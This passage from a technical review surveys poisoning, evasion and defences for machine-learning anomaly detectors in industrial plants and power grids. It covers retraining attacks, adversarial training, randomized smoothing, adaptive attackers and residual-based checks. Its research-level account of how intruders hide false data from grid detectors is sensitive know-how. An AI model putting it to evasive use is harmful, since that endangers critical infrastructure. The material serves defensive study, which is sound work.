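About 12% of the samples were attacks, so a program that raised an alarm on every sample would have an F1 of 0.22. At their worst, the three methods that compare a sample with its neighbours scored no higher. Each missed more than about 70% of attacked samples in at least one setting.

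These methods are vulnerable because they judge a new sample by the training samples closest to it. If the training set contains records of an attack, a repeat of that attack has close neighbours and looks normal, no matter how many correct records the set also contains. PCA and the histogram method summarise the training data as a whole, so a few bad records affect them less.

A stable detector can still miss many attacks. Isolation forest's performance didn't drop in any setting, but it missed 42% of attacked samples even after training on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues consider PCA and the SVM the best compromise. That seems right for these tests, since PCA's worst F1 score was well above the LSTM autoencoder's at 1% contamination.

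Similarity-targeted injection usually did less damage than random injection at low levels, but the three neighbour-based methods failed badly as the level rose. Feature noise made little difference to any detector, but its standard deviation was only 15% of each sensor's normal standard deviation. This result therefore doesn't show that detectors can tolerate larger or more persistent errors in stored readings.

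### How far the benchmark results apply

The benchmark doesn't include worst-case poisoning, in which an intruder calculates the most damaging false data for a particular detector, so PCA's good result is not evidence that it would withstand such an attack. Ozbek and colleagues cite 2009 work in which Rubinstein and colleagues showed that poisoning can distort PCA-based detectors. The benchmark also covers only one dataset, and its developers tuned some detectors much more than others. They tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder but left most of the classical methods at or near their default settings.

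The results were probably better than they would be in a plant, because the thresholds were set using clean data. In a plant, an error in the historian could affect both the training data and the data used to set the threshold.

The random split that Ozbek and colleagues used for most of their detectors may have had the opposite effect, because it could put records from the same attack, often seconds apart, in both the contaminated training set and the test set. A test attack could then have near-copies among the "normal" training records, which is the worst case for a neighbour-based method. For the LSTM autoencoder, some of the injected records may even have come from the test period. The results are therefore better evidence about repeated attacks than about new ones.

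A test in *COMET* (2026) supports this interpretation. The paper presents another detector that measures distances to stored examples. The detector remained robust on four of five datasets when it was retrained with synthetic anomalies added to 5%, 10% and 25% of the training time steps. These anomalies were scattered and varied, and they didn't come from the attacks or faults in the test data, so the content of the bad records may matter as much as their number.

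### Why each update creates an opening

Training a detector once, on carefully checked data, and never updating it would prevent new contamination, but the detector can become less accurate as crews replace equipment and operators alter production. CISA warns of this loss of accuracy and advises operators to keep updating models with new plant data. In one testbed, the process drifted so much between two sets of recordings that a detector trained on the older set was useless on the newer one until researchers retrained it.

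Retraining also lets recent readings change what the detector classifies as normal. Using only data that raised no alarm is a partial precaution, because it removes the attacks the detector recognises but keeps those it misses, which are the ones it most needs to learn to detect.

In the first study of deliberate poisoning under this precaution, *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested an autoencoder that was regularly retrained on new SWaT data. It resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the dataset, and they suggested that industrial detectors might be more robust than those used for images or malware.

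Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, found that poisoning could hide most of the SWaT attacks they selected. They assumed an intruder who controlled one sensor, knew everything about the detector and knew when it would retrain. The false readings went to the controller as well as the detector.

Poisoning was often slow. In many of the tests on synthetic data, the intruder needed several times as much false data as the original training set contained. Over such a long period, an operator might notice something wrong, or a natural change in the process might spoil the attempt. Attacks that had barely set off the detector before the poisoning were much easier to hide.

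In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) repeated the work on a simulated chemical plant that could react to false readings. Without poisoning, four attacks each triggered between 73 and 349 alarms. After poisoning, three triggered none, and the fourth triggered 71 immediately before the plant shut down, too late to be useful.

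Poisoning was harder because the plant's controllers responded to the false readings and disturbed other measurements, which could set off the detector or shut the plant down too early. These experiments show that an intruder can exploit retraining, but the researchers could use the simulator to learn how the plant would react. A real intruder would need similarly good knowledge of a real plant.

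### Making a retrained detector harder to poison

Both later studies propose the same three changes to the detector. The first is a lower alarm threshold, which made poisoning take longer and often made it fail. On SWaT, Kravchik and colleagues could lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without adding false alarms. A plant whose normal readings drift may not be able to lower its threshold as far.

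The second defence is to make the detector examine longer sequences of readings. This generally forced the intruder to supply more false data, and the average F1 score on SWaT fell only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.

The third defense is to run two detectors, one using short sequences and one using long ones, and respond to an alarm from either. An attacker needed 62 batches of false training data to make the pair miss one simulated attack, compared with 8 and 5 for the two detectors separately. This test used only synthetic data. A plant would also have to deal with false alarms from both detectors.

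Limiting the values a model can produce also helps. Kravchik and colleagues built such a limit into their network so that it could not learn to predict arbitrarily extreme readings, however long the poisoning continued.

### Protecting and checking the data

Provenance records show where data came from and who changed it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies in three other countries, recommends keeping these records in a digitally signed database that allows additions but no undetected changes. Software should check the database before each training run, and engineers should stop the run if the check fails.

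Signed records should expose someone who rewrites old historian data, if they were signed before the change. They would not stop the intruder in Kravchik and colleagues' experiments, whose readings were already false when they reached the archive. They also can't supply a missing attack label, although they can help engineers who know about the mistake find the faulty export. The guidance doesn't measure how much poisoning these records prevent.

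A plant can also set aside some trusted data and test each new model on it. In Ozbek and colleagues' benchmark, such a test revealed large drops in performance immediately, but only because the data included labelled attacks, which most plants lack. A test on normal data alone could miss poisoning like Kravchik and colleagues', which was designed to hide one attack without causing false alarms during normal operation. A useful test set therefore needs examples of the attacks that matter most to the plant, perhaps from a simulator or a controlled exercise.

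Engineers can try to clean contaminated data before training a detector. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, start training an autoencoder and measure how its reconstruction of each record changes over the first ten rounds. They remove the records whose reconstructions change in unusual ways. Across ten datasets and eight detectors, this cleaning improved average F1 by 11.2% while keeping at least 90% of the normal records.

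The data-cleaning method that Masakuna and colleagues tested became ineffective when contamination was heavy, and it also removed records from clean data. In a plant, those records might be of rare but legitimate events such as start-ups, which could then cause false alarms. The tests used network traffic, card payments, heart recordings and images, but not plant sensor readings or poisoned data designed to survive the cleaning.

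Robust statistics reduce the influence of extreme values without removing records by hand. For example, the average of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 40 is 16, but the median is 10. The minimum covariance determinant method, tested in Ozbek and colleagues' benchmark, applies the same idea by ignoring outlying samples when it calculates the centre of the data. Its F1 score still fell by 0.13 in the worst setting, and was the lowest of the eleven methods when the training data was clean. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee warn in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection* that some robust methods overcompensate and raise more false alarms when the training data was clean.

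NSA also suggests adding more good data to outnumber the bad. This may not help neighbour-based detectors, whose scores in the benchmark collapsed even though clean records outnumbered attack records by 100 to 1.

### Staged updates and rollback

Engineers can reduce the risk of a bad update by testing the retrained model before it replaces the old one. CISA recommends starting on separate test equipment, then using more realistic systems outside production, and only then moving to the live plant. The NSA says operators should revalidate a model each time they add new data.

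The comparison should include both an older trusted model and the most recent one. If each update changes the detector only slightly, comparing it with last month's version may never reveal a large shift that built up over a year. The NSA's rule of thumb has the same weakness because it treats slow changes as probable drift and abrupt ones as probable attacks. The rule may help with crude tampering, but Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning was gradual.

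If an update is bad, engineers can return to an earlier model. CISA advises operators to maintain a known good state and know when to restore a system from backup. Rebuilding a model can also be quick. In Ozbek and colleagues' tests, training took 1.5 seconds for PCA and less than five minutes for the slowest detector. Working out when the contamination began is harder but necessary, because every model trained after that date may have learned from the corrupted data. An older model may also no longer fit the plant, so CISA recommends setting limits in advance for when to stop using the AI system and return to conventional systems.

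## Training detectors to resist altered inputs

Adversarial training is one of the most widely used defences against evasion. Engineers take examples of attacks, alter them as an intruder might to avoid detection, label them as attacks, and add them to the training data. Altered readings can be useful when they are labelled correctly, unlike the mislabelled attacks that make contaminated training data harmful to a detector.

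### Adversarial training

Researchers usually write adversarial training as a min-max problem, a contest in which one side tries to make a number small and the other tries to make it large:

min over *h* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*h*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

- ***x*** is a sample that the detector reads.
- ***y*** is its correct label, normal or attack.
- ***δ*** is the list of changes that an intruder makes to the sample.
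- ***S*** is the set of changes that the intruder is allowed to make.
- ***h*** is the detector, which turns a sample into a prediction.
- ***L*** is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.
- **E** is the average over the training data.

The maximum represents the intruder and is the highest loss that an allowed change to each sample can cause. For a tank about to overflow, the worst change might be the one that makes the readings look most normal. The minimum represents the engineer, who adjusts the detector to keep the average of these worst-case losses low. Training alternates between finding the worst changes and adjusting the detector, because each adjustment affects which changes cause the most error.

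Software can't try every change in *S*, so it searches for a bad one, and training covers only the changes it finds. Training also needs the label *y*, which requires examples of attacks, and most plants have none of their own.

A lot depends on the choice of *S*. For images, researchers usually allow any change too small for a person to notice. In a plant, an intruder can make a very large change, such as reporting an overflowing tank as half full, as long as it is consistent with the other readings. But many small changes are impossible because they contradict the physics. According to *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), attacks designed for images fail to produce feasible examples in fields with such constraints.

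Training on infeasible examples sometimes helps. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that it protected a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) against realistic attacks. It did not protect a malware detector, because realistic attacks changed the data in different directions and much more aggressively than the training examples did.

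### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee about changes that the search missed. Randomized smoothing does give one, although it is narrow. The software makes many copies of a sample, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer:

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* for which P[*f*(*x* + *u*) = *c*] is largest

Here *f* is the original detector, *g* is the smoothed one, and P means probability. The noise *u* follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independently for each feature. A feature is a number the detector reads, such as an average voltage.

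Suppose there are two classes, and *f* assigns a noisy copy to the winning class with probability *p*. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a radius within which no change can alter the decision of *g*:

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed value has a 90% chance of falling below its mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

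The formula comes from a worst-case calculation. A change of length *d* moves every noisy copy by *d*. At worst, this reduces the winning class's share of the vote from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). The share stays above one half, and the decision stays the same, as long as *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

With σ = 0.10 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.128. A change of 0.10 in one feature is within the certified radius. The same change in two features has length 0.10 × √2 ≈ 0.141, which is outside it. A change of 0.10 in each of 34 features has length 0.10 × √34 ≈ 0.58, more than four times the radius. The detector might still classify that sample correctly, but the certificate doesn't cover it.

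Greater agreement among the copies wouldn't solve this, because certifying a length of 0.58 with the same noise would require fewer than about three copies in a billion to disagree with the majority. Stronger noise would also enlarge the radius, and σ = 0.46 would be enough if *p* stayed at 0.9. But noise that strong could hide the differences between normal operation and an attack, which would lower *p*.

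A certificate also doesn't show that the decision is correct. If the smoothed detector mistakes an attack for normal operation, the formula certifies that mistake in the same way. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures an attack's strength by the certified radius within which the smoothed classifier keeps giving the wrong answer. In practice the guarantee is also probabilistic, because the software has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies.

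### Stress tests and physically feasible changes

Hoque and colleagues tried both defences on the random forest they had trained on paired recordings of network traffic and electrical measurements. It used 34 features, 22 physical and 12 from the network. Its macro-F1 on unaltered data was 0.96, a score inflated by shuffled testing. Four simulated attackers could change each feature within their reach by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. The table gives the macro-F1 after these changes.

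| Attacker | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tries random changes to physical features | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Calculates the changes on a substitute detector | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adapts the changes by querying the deployed detector | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Adapts the changes and also alters network features | 0.34 | 0.55 |

These are feature-space stress tests rather than feasible manipulations of a grid. The simulated attacker directly edits the averages and packet counts that the detector reads, and real equipment might not be able to produce the edited values. Hoque and colleagues treat the results as bounds on the damage that changes of this size can do, though a better search might find changes of the same size that do more damage.

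The first two rows show how a weak test can make a detector seem more robust than it is. Changes calculated on a substitute lowered the score no more than random changes did, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of calculating useful changes for a random forest. The score fell much further once the attacker could query the detector itself.

Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.10 achieved a macro-F1 of 0.80 against the attacker who adapted changes to the physical features, about the same as adversarial training. This score is measured, not certified. A change of a tenth of a standard deviation in all 22 physical features has length 0.47, well outside the radius in the example above.

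The smoothed detector raised false alarms on 9.1% of normal windows. With half-second windows, that would be about 655 false alarms an hour, too many for any control room to use the detector. Hoque and colleagues present this rate as a trade-off of smoothing, but the ordinary detector also misclassified about 9% of normal windows in a separate test on a random quarter of the data. Smoothing may therefore have added few of these alarms.

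In another experiment, Hoque and colleagues restricted the attacker to false data that matched a physically possible state of the grid under the DC model, so the DC residual test couldn't flag it. They trained and tested a random forest on 1,200 normal and 1,200 falsified states of a simulated 14-bus grid. When the attacker chose the feasible data that the random forest was least likely to recognise, macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33.

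In a variant with some lines unmetered, the detector's macro-F1 on clean data was 0.89, and its recall under attack fell to 0.26. Hoque and colleagues added feasible false data to the training set, including examples that had deceived the detector. Recall under attack rose to 0.53, while macro-F1 on clean data fell to 0.84. Training on feasible examples worked better than ordinary adversarial training.

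The 0.05 drop in macro-F1 on clean data would matter most if it came from extra false alarms, but macro-F1 doesn't show how much of the drop they caused.

Hoque and colleagues repeated the clean test on 15 random splits of the data, and macro-F1 stayed between 0.935 and 0.960. They conclude that the collapse under attack isn't due to chance. This is plausible for a fall as large as 0.97 to 0.33, but they measured only the clean score on these splits, so the size of the recovery to 0.53 is less certain. The experiment also used the DC model, and an AC estimator would generally flag some of this false data.

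### Whether the attacker adapts to the defence

Many defences in other fields looked strong until someone who knew how they worked attacked them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper about AI systems that retrieve documents, summarises this history. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting altered inputs. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one conference and found that seven made attacks harder to calculate without making the model robust. Tramèr and colleagues then defeated thirteen more. The usual conclusion is that a fair test needs an attacker who knows the defence and can adapt to it.

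By that standard, some of the best recent results are weak evidence. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested 15 network intrusion detectors on attack records altered in eight ways. These detectors read summaries of network traffic, not plant measurements. On average, 56% of the altered records passed as normal before adversarial training and 25% afterwards. That is a relative fall of 55%, although the paper reports 44.46%.

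The attacker in that study calculated all the alterations on one substitute network and did not adapt to the defence. The same eight kinds of alteration appeared in both training and testing. A second classifier identified with 97% accuracy which method had produced a record, so each method evidently leaves recognisable traces. The retrained detectors may have learned those traces, which would be of little use against a method absent from training.

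Jia and colleagues trained separate classifiers to distinguish altered SWaT and WADI data from the original. Accuracy was at least 99% when the test alterations were of the same kind and size as those in training. But on SWaT, classifiers trained on sensor changes of 10% did no better than chance on changes of 1%.

Training on the small changes worked much better. A random forest trained on sensor changes of 1% recognised all the other alterations of SWaT data with 99% accuracy, and on WADI random forests did well whichever alterations they were trained on. Jia and colleagues conclude that a neural network trained this way doesn't generalise across systems and attacks, and note that the random forests did better overall. No one attacked these classifiers themselves, so the results cover only alterations designed to deceive a different detector.

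*Baiting AI* directly compares attackers with different levels of knowledge. Its five neural-network detectors monitored a liquid-mixing testbed while the attacker disturbed the process and tried to avoid detection. After adversarial training, the detectors' recall was 0.68 to 0.73 against black-box attackers, with a precision of about 0.6. Recall was 0.43 to 0.50 against attackers with partial knowledge who worked slowly and subtly, and 0.05 to 0.08 against white-box attackers.

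The lowest detection rate comes from *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025), which simulated grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses and an attacker who continually learned the detector's latest settings. Detectors trained with two versions of adversarial training detected none of the altered false data on any of the grids. The same detectors had accuracies between 0.895 and 0.989 on legitimate measurements and ordinary false data, so a standard test would not have revealed this failure.

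*Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial training against an attacker who knew the detector and its training data. On four simulated grids with 14 to 300 buses, an ordinary neural network detected 30% to 40% of altered samples, and adversarial training raised this to between 59% and 64%.

The table orders these results by how much the attacker could learn about the retrained detector.

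| Study | Attacker's access | Altered attacks detected |
|---|---|---:|
| Alatawi | None; used a substitute | 75% |
| *Baiting AI* | None | 68–73% |
| Hoque and colleagues, feasible changes | Could test data on the detector | 53% |
| Riya and colleagues | Knew the model and its training data | 59–64% |
| *Baiting AI* | Full knowledge | 5–8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Continually learned the latest settings | 0% |

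The studies used different systems and false-alarm rates, so small differences between rows mean little. But *Baiting AI* shows the same large fall within a single study. The attacker's access seems to matter more than how researchers trained the detectors.

The bottom two rows show a worst case. An intruder in a plant would struggle to obtain every new version of a detector or test data on it unnoticed, but an insider, or someone who had taken over the computer that runs the detector, might manage it.

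### Ensembles and changing models

An ensemble combines several detectors, commonly by a vote. This helps if the detectors make different mistakes. If three detectors each missed 40% of altered attacks independently, responding to an alarm from any of them would reduce the misses to about 6%, though it could also nearly triple the false alarms. If all three missed the same attacks, the ensemble would still miss 40%.

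Alatawi's results are close to the second case. Ensembles of the strongest ordinary models let through 52% to 60% of altered records, compared with an average of 56% for single models. For one kind of alteration, the figure was 98%. The models had similar weaknesses, and Alatawi had chosen them for their scores on clean data, not for their differences.

An ensemble with adversarial training let through only 3% of altered inputs, compared with an average of 25% for single models with the same training. Alatawi built the ensemble from the best of those models, and most of the gain came from that choice. On an index that combines classification scores with resistance to evasion, the average model scored 0.80, the best model alone 0.95 and the ensemble 0.98.

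*Baiting AI* tested an ensemble of three kinds of neural network, whose recall averaged only 0.33 across the types of attack. Thresholds that adjusted to recent conditions gave 0.37, and adversarial training gave 0.49 against a static attacker and 0.45 against an adaptive one. The best combination, which added a detector trained by trial and error, reached 0.52. The comparison does not include false-alarm rates, so it is unclear whether the higher recall came with more false alarms.

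A moving-target defence changes the detector regularly, so what an intruder has learned about it goes out of date. Chen and colleagues made ten variants of one neural network, retrained them on different sets of false data, and combined their outputs by voting. When six of the ten were adversarially trained, the group detected 94.2% of altered false data on the 14-bus grid. Simpler defences that used random variation or ensembles detected between 72% and 92% across the three grids.

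Comparing the group's 94.2% with the fixed detectors' 0% isn't fair. The attacker knew the current settings of the fixed detectors, but calculated the false data for the group from the original network, not from the ten variants in use. Part of the difference therefore comes from keeping the current variants secret. That is a legitimate advantage as long as the operator replaces the variants faster than an intruder can learn them. Producing the group took about 64 minutes for the 14-bus grid. Chen and colleagues exceeded 99% only when they also changed the electrical properties of some lines, which goes beyond training.

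Riya and colleagues hid a different detail from the attacker. Their method, pseudo-feature padding, adds extra numbers to each sample before the neural network processes it. Software finds the readings that matter least to the network's decision and draws the extra numbers at random from their usual distributions. Detection rose to between 92% and 96%, but the attacker, who knew everything else about the detector, didn't know about the padding.

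Secrecy probably accounts for much of this result. Padding every sample with zeros, which are neither random nor informative, worked almost as well, with detection between 93% and 95%, and slightly better on two of the four grids. Riya and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the zeros could exploit them. They expect random padding to be harder to exploit but leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work. Until someone does those tests, 92% to 96% is best read as the detection rate against an intruder who doesn't know about the defence.

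### Abstaining when the detector is unsure

A detector can also abstain, classifying a sample only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and sending the rest to a second check, such as an analyst or an independent set of measurements.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on their paired recordings. They measured confidence as the share of trees in the random forest that voted for the winning class. Confidence averaged 0.93 for correct decisions and 0.65 for wrong ones. The 20% of windows with the lowest confidence contained 88% of the errors, and macro-F1 on the other 80% was 0.993.

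But sending 20% of windows to the second check creates a lot of work. An analyst would have received about 306 cases from these recordings in less than 13 minutes, or one every 2.5 seconds. Most of the recorded windows came from attacks, so a detector watching a normally operating grid might be unsure less often. The test also used shuffled data, which had inflated this detector's other scores.

Abstention seems more promising when the second check uses new information. On real substation traffic, Hoque and colleagues' detector read only the headers of network messages, so it often missed attacks that changed the values inside the messages. Its confidence was below 0.7 for between 91% and 96% of the windows it missed. Sending those windows to a check of the physical measurements would add evidence that the headers lack. An analyst with only the same headers could do little better than the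 detector.

These errors occurred without anyone trying to make the detector confident. The attacker in the feasible-changes experiment did try, by choosing the data that the detector rated least likely to be an attack. Hoque and colleagues didn't test abstention against that attacker, and there is no reason to expect low confidence to reveal an attack designed to make the detector confident.

### What training can't fix

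Training alone can make a detector considerably harder to deceive when the intruder doesn't know it well. In the studies above, trained detectors caught roughly 70% to 75% of altered attacks by such intruders. They caught about half to two thirds when the attacker could test data on the detector or knew how it worked, and few or none in the worst cases. None of these figures comes from a working plant.

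Better searches and more realistic examples may close part of the remaining gap, as the improvement from feasible training data suggests. But the gap can't close completely, because a detector classifies identical readings the same way. If an intruder controls enough readings to make an attack look exactly like normal operation, *S* in the min-max formula contains a change that turns an attacked sample into a normal one. The detector then either misses the attack or raises a false alarm on the normal sample.

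More generally, if the altered readings follow the same distribution as normal ones, recall equals the false-alarm rate. A detector that flags 1% of normal samples will flag 1% of these attacks, regardless of its design or training. The only way to do better is to make *S* smaller or give the detector information the intruder can't alter.

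## Physical checks and protected measurements

A detector can't recover information that its inputs don't contain. Defenders can still check the readings for properties that the usual tests don't cover, or change which readings an intruder can falsify.

### What each kind of data can reveal

Hoque and colleagues tested this limit on recorded control-centre traffic in IEC 104, a common grid protocol. They divided the traffic into 7,107 two-minute windows, of which 637 contained an attack. Their detector read only the message headers, which show which devices communicate, how often and with what type of message.

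| Attack | What changes | Recall |
|---|---|---:|
| Blocked reports | Pattern of traffic | 0.98 |
| Replayed messages | Pattern of traffic | 0.87 |
| Interception between two devices | Values | 0.35 |
| Posing as a legitimate device | Values | 0.32 |
| Changed values | Values | 0.11 |

Hoque and colleagues also measured how unusual the commands in each window were. The attacks introduced no new types of command, and only interception made the sequence noticeably more unusual than normal. The researchers conclude that a better model of the headers wouldn't help, because the headers don't contain the altered value. But even the lowest recall was well above the 2.4% false-alarm rate, so the headers must have contained some indirect traces of these attacks.

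Three detectors were tested on a simulated 14-bus grid: the residual-based detector described earlier, one that used network features, and one that used both. Each had a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

| Detector's inputs | Recall, unusual traffic | Recall, inconsistent values | Recall, values that fit the grid model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network features | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Residuals | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
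| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Combining the inputs was enough to catch the first two kinds of attack, but all three detectors did no better than chance on false data that fitted the grid model. The network features were simulated, so the result illustrates this limit more than it independently confirms it.

None of the three detectors used the estimated state itself, which may be unusual even when all the readings agree.

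### Two tests on the estimated state

To use this information, Hoque and colleagues ran a full AC estimator repeatedly while simulated demand changed, and applied two tests to the estimates.

One test looks for unexpected change over time. It forecasts a state variable, such as a bus's voltage angle, by extending its recent trend, and divides the forecast error by its normal standard deviation:

*ι*ₜ = (*x̂*ₜ − *x̃*ₜ) / *σ*

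Here *x̂*ₜ is the new estimate, *x̃*ₜ the forecast and *σ* the standard deviation. The test then adds up the errors, so that several small surprises in the same direction can raise an alarm together. The usual formula for such a running total is

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *ι*ₜ − *k*)

where *k* is a small allowance for normal variation. A second total covers changes in the opposite direction. The known limit of this test is that it can miss a change slow enough to resemble an ordinary trend.

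The other test measures how far the estimate is from the usual range of grid states. It reduces past estimates to *K* directions with principal component analysis and calculates

*ρ* = ‖*q* − *P*ₖ*q*‖

The list *q* contains the estimated state variables, each measured in standard deviations from its average. *P*ₖ*q* is its reconstruction from the *K* directions, and *ρ* is the distance between the two. The test also keeps a running total of this distance. It can't detect a false state that lies within the usual range.

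A few directions are enough because a change in demand moves many voltages and angles together. Hoque and colleagues chose *K* using only normal data and needed 8 directions for the 235 state variables of the IEEE 118-bus grid.

They then simulated attacks that moved one angle by a fixed amount at each estimate. The false data exactly matched the AC equations, so the residual test couldn't detect it. The table gives the share of attacks that each new test detected, out of 50 at each rate of change.

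| Change per estimate | Change over time | Distance from usual states | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10° and 0.50° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05° | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02° | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

In the full simulation of the larger grid, the distance test detected every attack at rates down to 0.05 degrees per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected 48% of attacks, compared with 14% for the test of change over time. The distance test detected every attack on a 14-bus grid at the slowest rate, and a theoretical calculation predicted nearly the same result for the larger grid. Results from small grids may therefore not hold for larger ones.

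The false-alarm rates look manageable. Hoque and colleagues aimed for 5% per sequence of 40 estimates, which would mean about two false alarms a day at one estimate a minute. The distance test did better, with one false alarm in 90 normal sequences, but that is too few sequences to measure such a low rate precisely.

However, these sequences came from an artificial model of demand. Hoque and colleagues expect real daily and seasonal patterns to require somewhat more directions. The experiment also didn't cover line outages, which could move normal states outside the learned range, or intruders who design false data to pass both tests.

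### False data that is too clean

Some false data is detectable because it contains too little noise. In experiments, Liu and colleagues found that data generated by neural networks produced abnormally small residuals. The networks had learned the predictable relationships between readings but not the meters' random errors. The usual test missed this because it raises an alarm only when the residual is too large.

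The researchers therefore added a lower threshold. On the 14-bus grid, their two-sided test raises an alarm when the total mismatch *J* is below 25.0 or above 59.7. Both thresholds come from normal data, so engineers don't need examples of attacks to set them. The researchers tested three kinds of neural network on two AC grids, using demand patterns recorded in Texas.

| Grid | Median *J*, normal | Median *J*, false data | Detected by usual test | Detected by two-sided test |
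|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 buses | 40.2 | 1.9–10.0 | 1–5% | 89–93% |
| 118 buses | 354.7 | 8.0–16.0 | 2–5% | 99% |

Both tests flagged about 4% of normal samples, so the improvement didn't come from extra false alarms. Using *J* also adds almost no computation, because the estimator already calculates it.

Three standard outlier detectors did worse, despite being more complicated. Trained on the full list of normal residuals, they flagged at most 6% of the false data, because they look for samples far from the normal ones and the false data's residuals were unusually close to zero. A support vector machine trained on 100 labelled examples of each class reached an F1 score of at least 0.98 using the same residuals.

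A follow-up, *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026), tested what happens when operators switch lines in or out. Switching is a serious problem for many learned detectors because a new layout changes what normal readings look like. But the expected value of *J* during normal operation is *m* − *n*, which is the same for every layout if the numbers of readings and state variables stay the same.

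The paper also gives a condition under which the gap between normal and false data survives the change. Suppose the random part of the false data's error has at most a fraction *c* of the normal noise variance in every direction, and its systematic part adds at most *b* to *J*. Then the average *J* for normal data exceeds that for false data by at least

(1 − *c*)(*m* − *n*) − *b*

This formula does not depend on which lines are in service. The researchers trained a small neural network on *J* under one layout of the 14-bus grid and tested it under others without retraining. Its F1 score was 0.995 on the original layout and averaged 0.994 across layouts. The score of the same kind of network trained on the raw readings fell from 0.750 to zero. On grids with 39, 57 and 118 buses, the *J*-based detector's average score was between 0.986 and 0.999.

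Both papers found that the method works less well when the errors of different meters are correlated. With correlated errors, the label-free test in the first paper detected only 70% of the false data from one type of network, and the F1 score in the second paper dropped to about 0.64. Meters in one substation might well share some sources of error, so engineers should measure how correlated the errors are before relying on the method.

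More fundamentally, these tests detect only one way of producing false data, and the researchers leave intruders who adapt to the new test to future work. The coordinated errors that Liu, Ning and Reiter described in 2009 don't change the residual, including its normal noise, so a lower threshold doesn't help against them. The lower threshold is still worth including because it is easy to add, but a normal value of *J* doesn't prove that the data is genuine.

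### Learning the grid's equations from its readings

The residual test requires an accurate table *H*. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the corresponding relationships from recent readings. The method finds the directions in which normal readings vary and treats all other directions as violating the grid's equations. It raises an alarm when too much of a new sample lies in those other directions.

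Before this calculation, software commonly rescales the readings by dividing each meter's readings by that meter's standard deviation. This changes the numerical relationships between meters, so the forbidden directions no longer match those of the grid's own equations. Li and colleagues instead divide the whole sample by one number and subtract the average sample, which leaves the relationships intact in the DC model.

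Li and colleagues tested the method on grids with 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses, using demand data from a Pittsburgh power company. The false data moved the estimated states by more than 5% while the ordinary residual stayed low. An isolation forest failed on all four grids. An LSTM and a transformer-based detector worked about as well as the new method on the smallest grid, but on larger grids they located the attack poorly and raised false alarms afterwards. The new method's score rose clearly during the attack on every grid. Li and colleagues present this comparison mainly as graphs of scores over time, so it doesn't give recall at a common false-alarm rate.

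The method worked up to a noise level of about 0.01 per unit, or 1% of the reference value, which the researchers consider typical of precise grid meters. It also tolerated some missing data. On the 118-bus grid, F1 fell by less than 0.2 when fewer than 135 meters were missing. With the AC model, the attack period remained visible but the scores varied more, because the allowed directions change with the state of the grid.

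The residual theorem applies to this method too. The method responds only to the part of an error that the grid's equations can't produce, so it misses an error that is perfectly consistent with them. Li and colleagues argue that an intruder who learns the equations from noisy readings will get them slightly wrong, and needs a more accurate estimate than the defender does. That may give the defender an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee detection.

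### Protecting enough meters

Protecting meters can give a guarantee, at least in the DC model. Suppose an intruder can't alter a certain group of readings, and let *H*ₚ be the rows of *H* for those readings. Since a consistent error *a* = *Hc* must be zero at every protected meter,

*H*ₚ*c* = 0

If the protected readings alone determine the whole state, the only solution is *c* = 0, so an intruder who controls all the other meters still cannot produce consistent false data.

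In the earlier example of three meters on one line, protecting any one of them would be enough. An intruder who falsified the other two would set off the alarm, and engineers would know which meter's reading was correct.

In a system with *m* meters and *n* unknown state variables, a full guarantee requires at least *n* protected meters. With fewer, at least *m* − *n* + 1 meters remain exposed, and an attacker who controls that many can always produce consistent false data, according to a result by Liu, Ning and Reiter cited in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* mentions several hundred protected meters for a large system. MISO's estimator, with 54,433 buses, would need 54,432 for the voltage angles alone.

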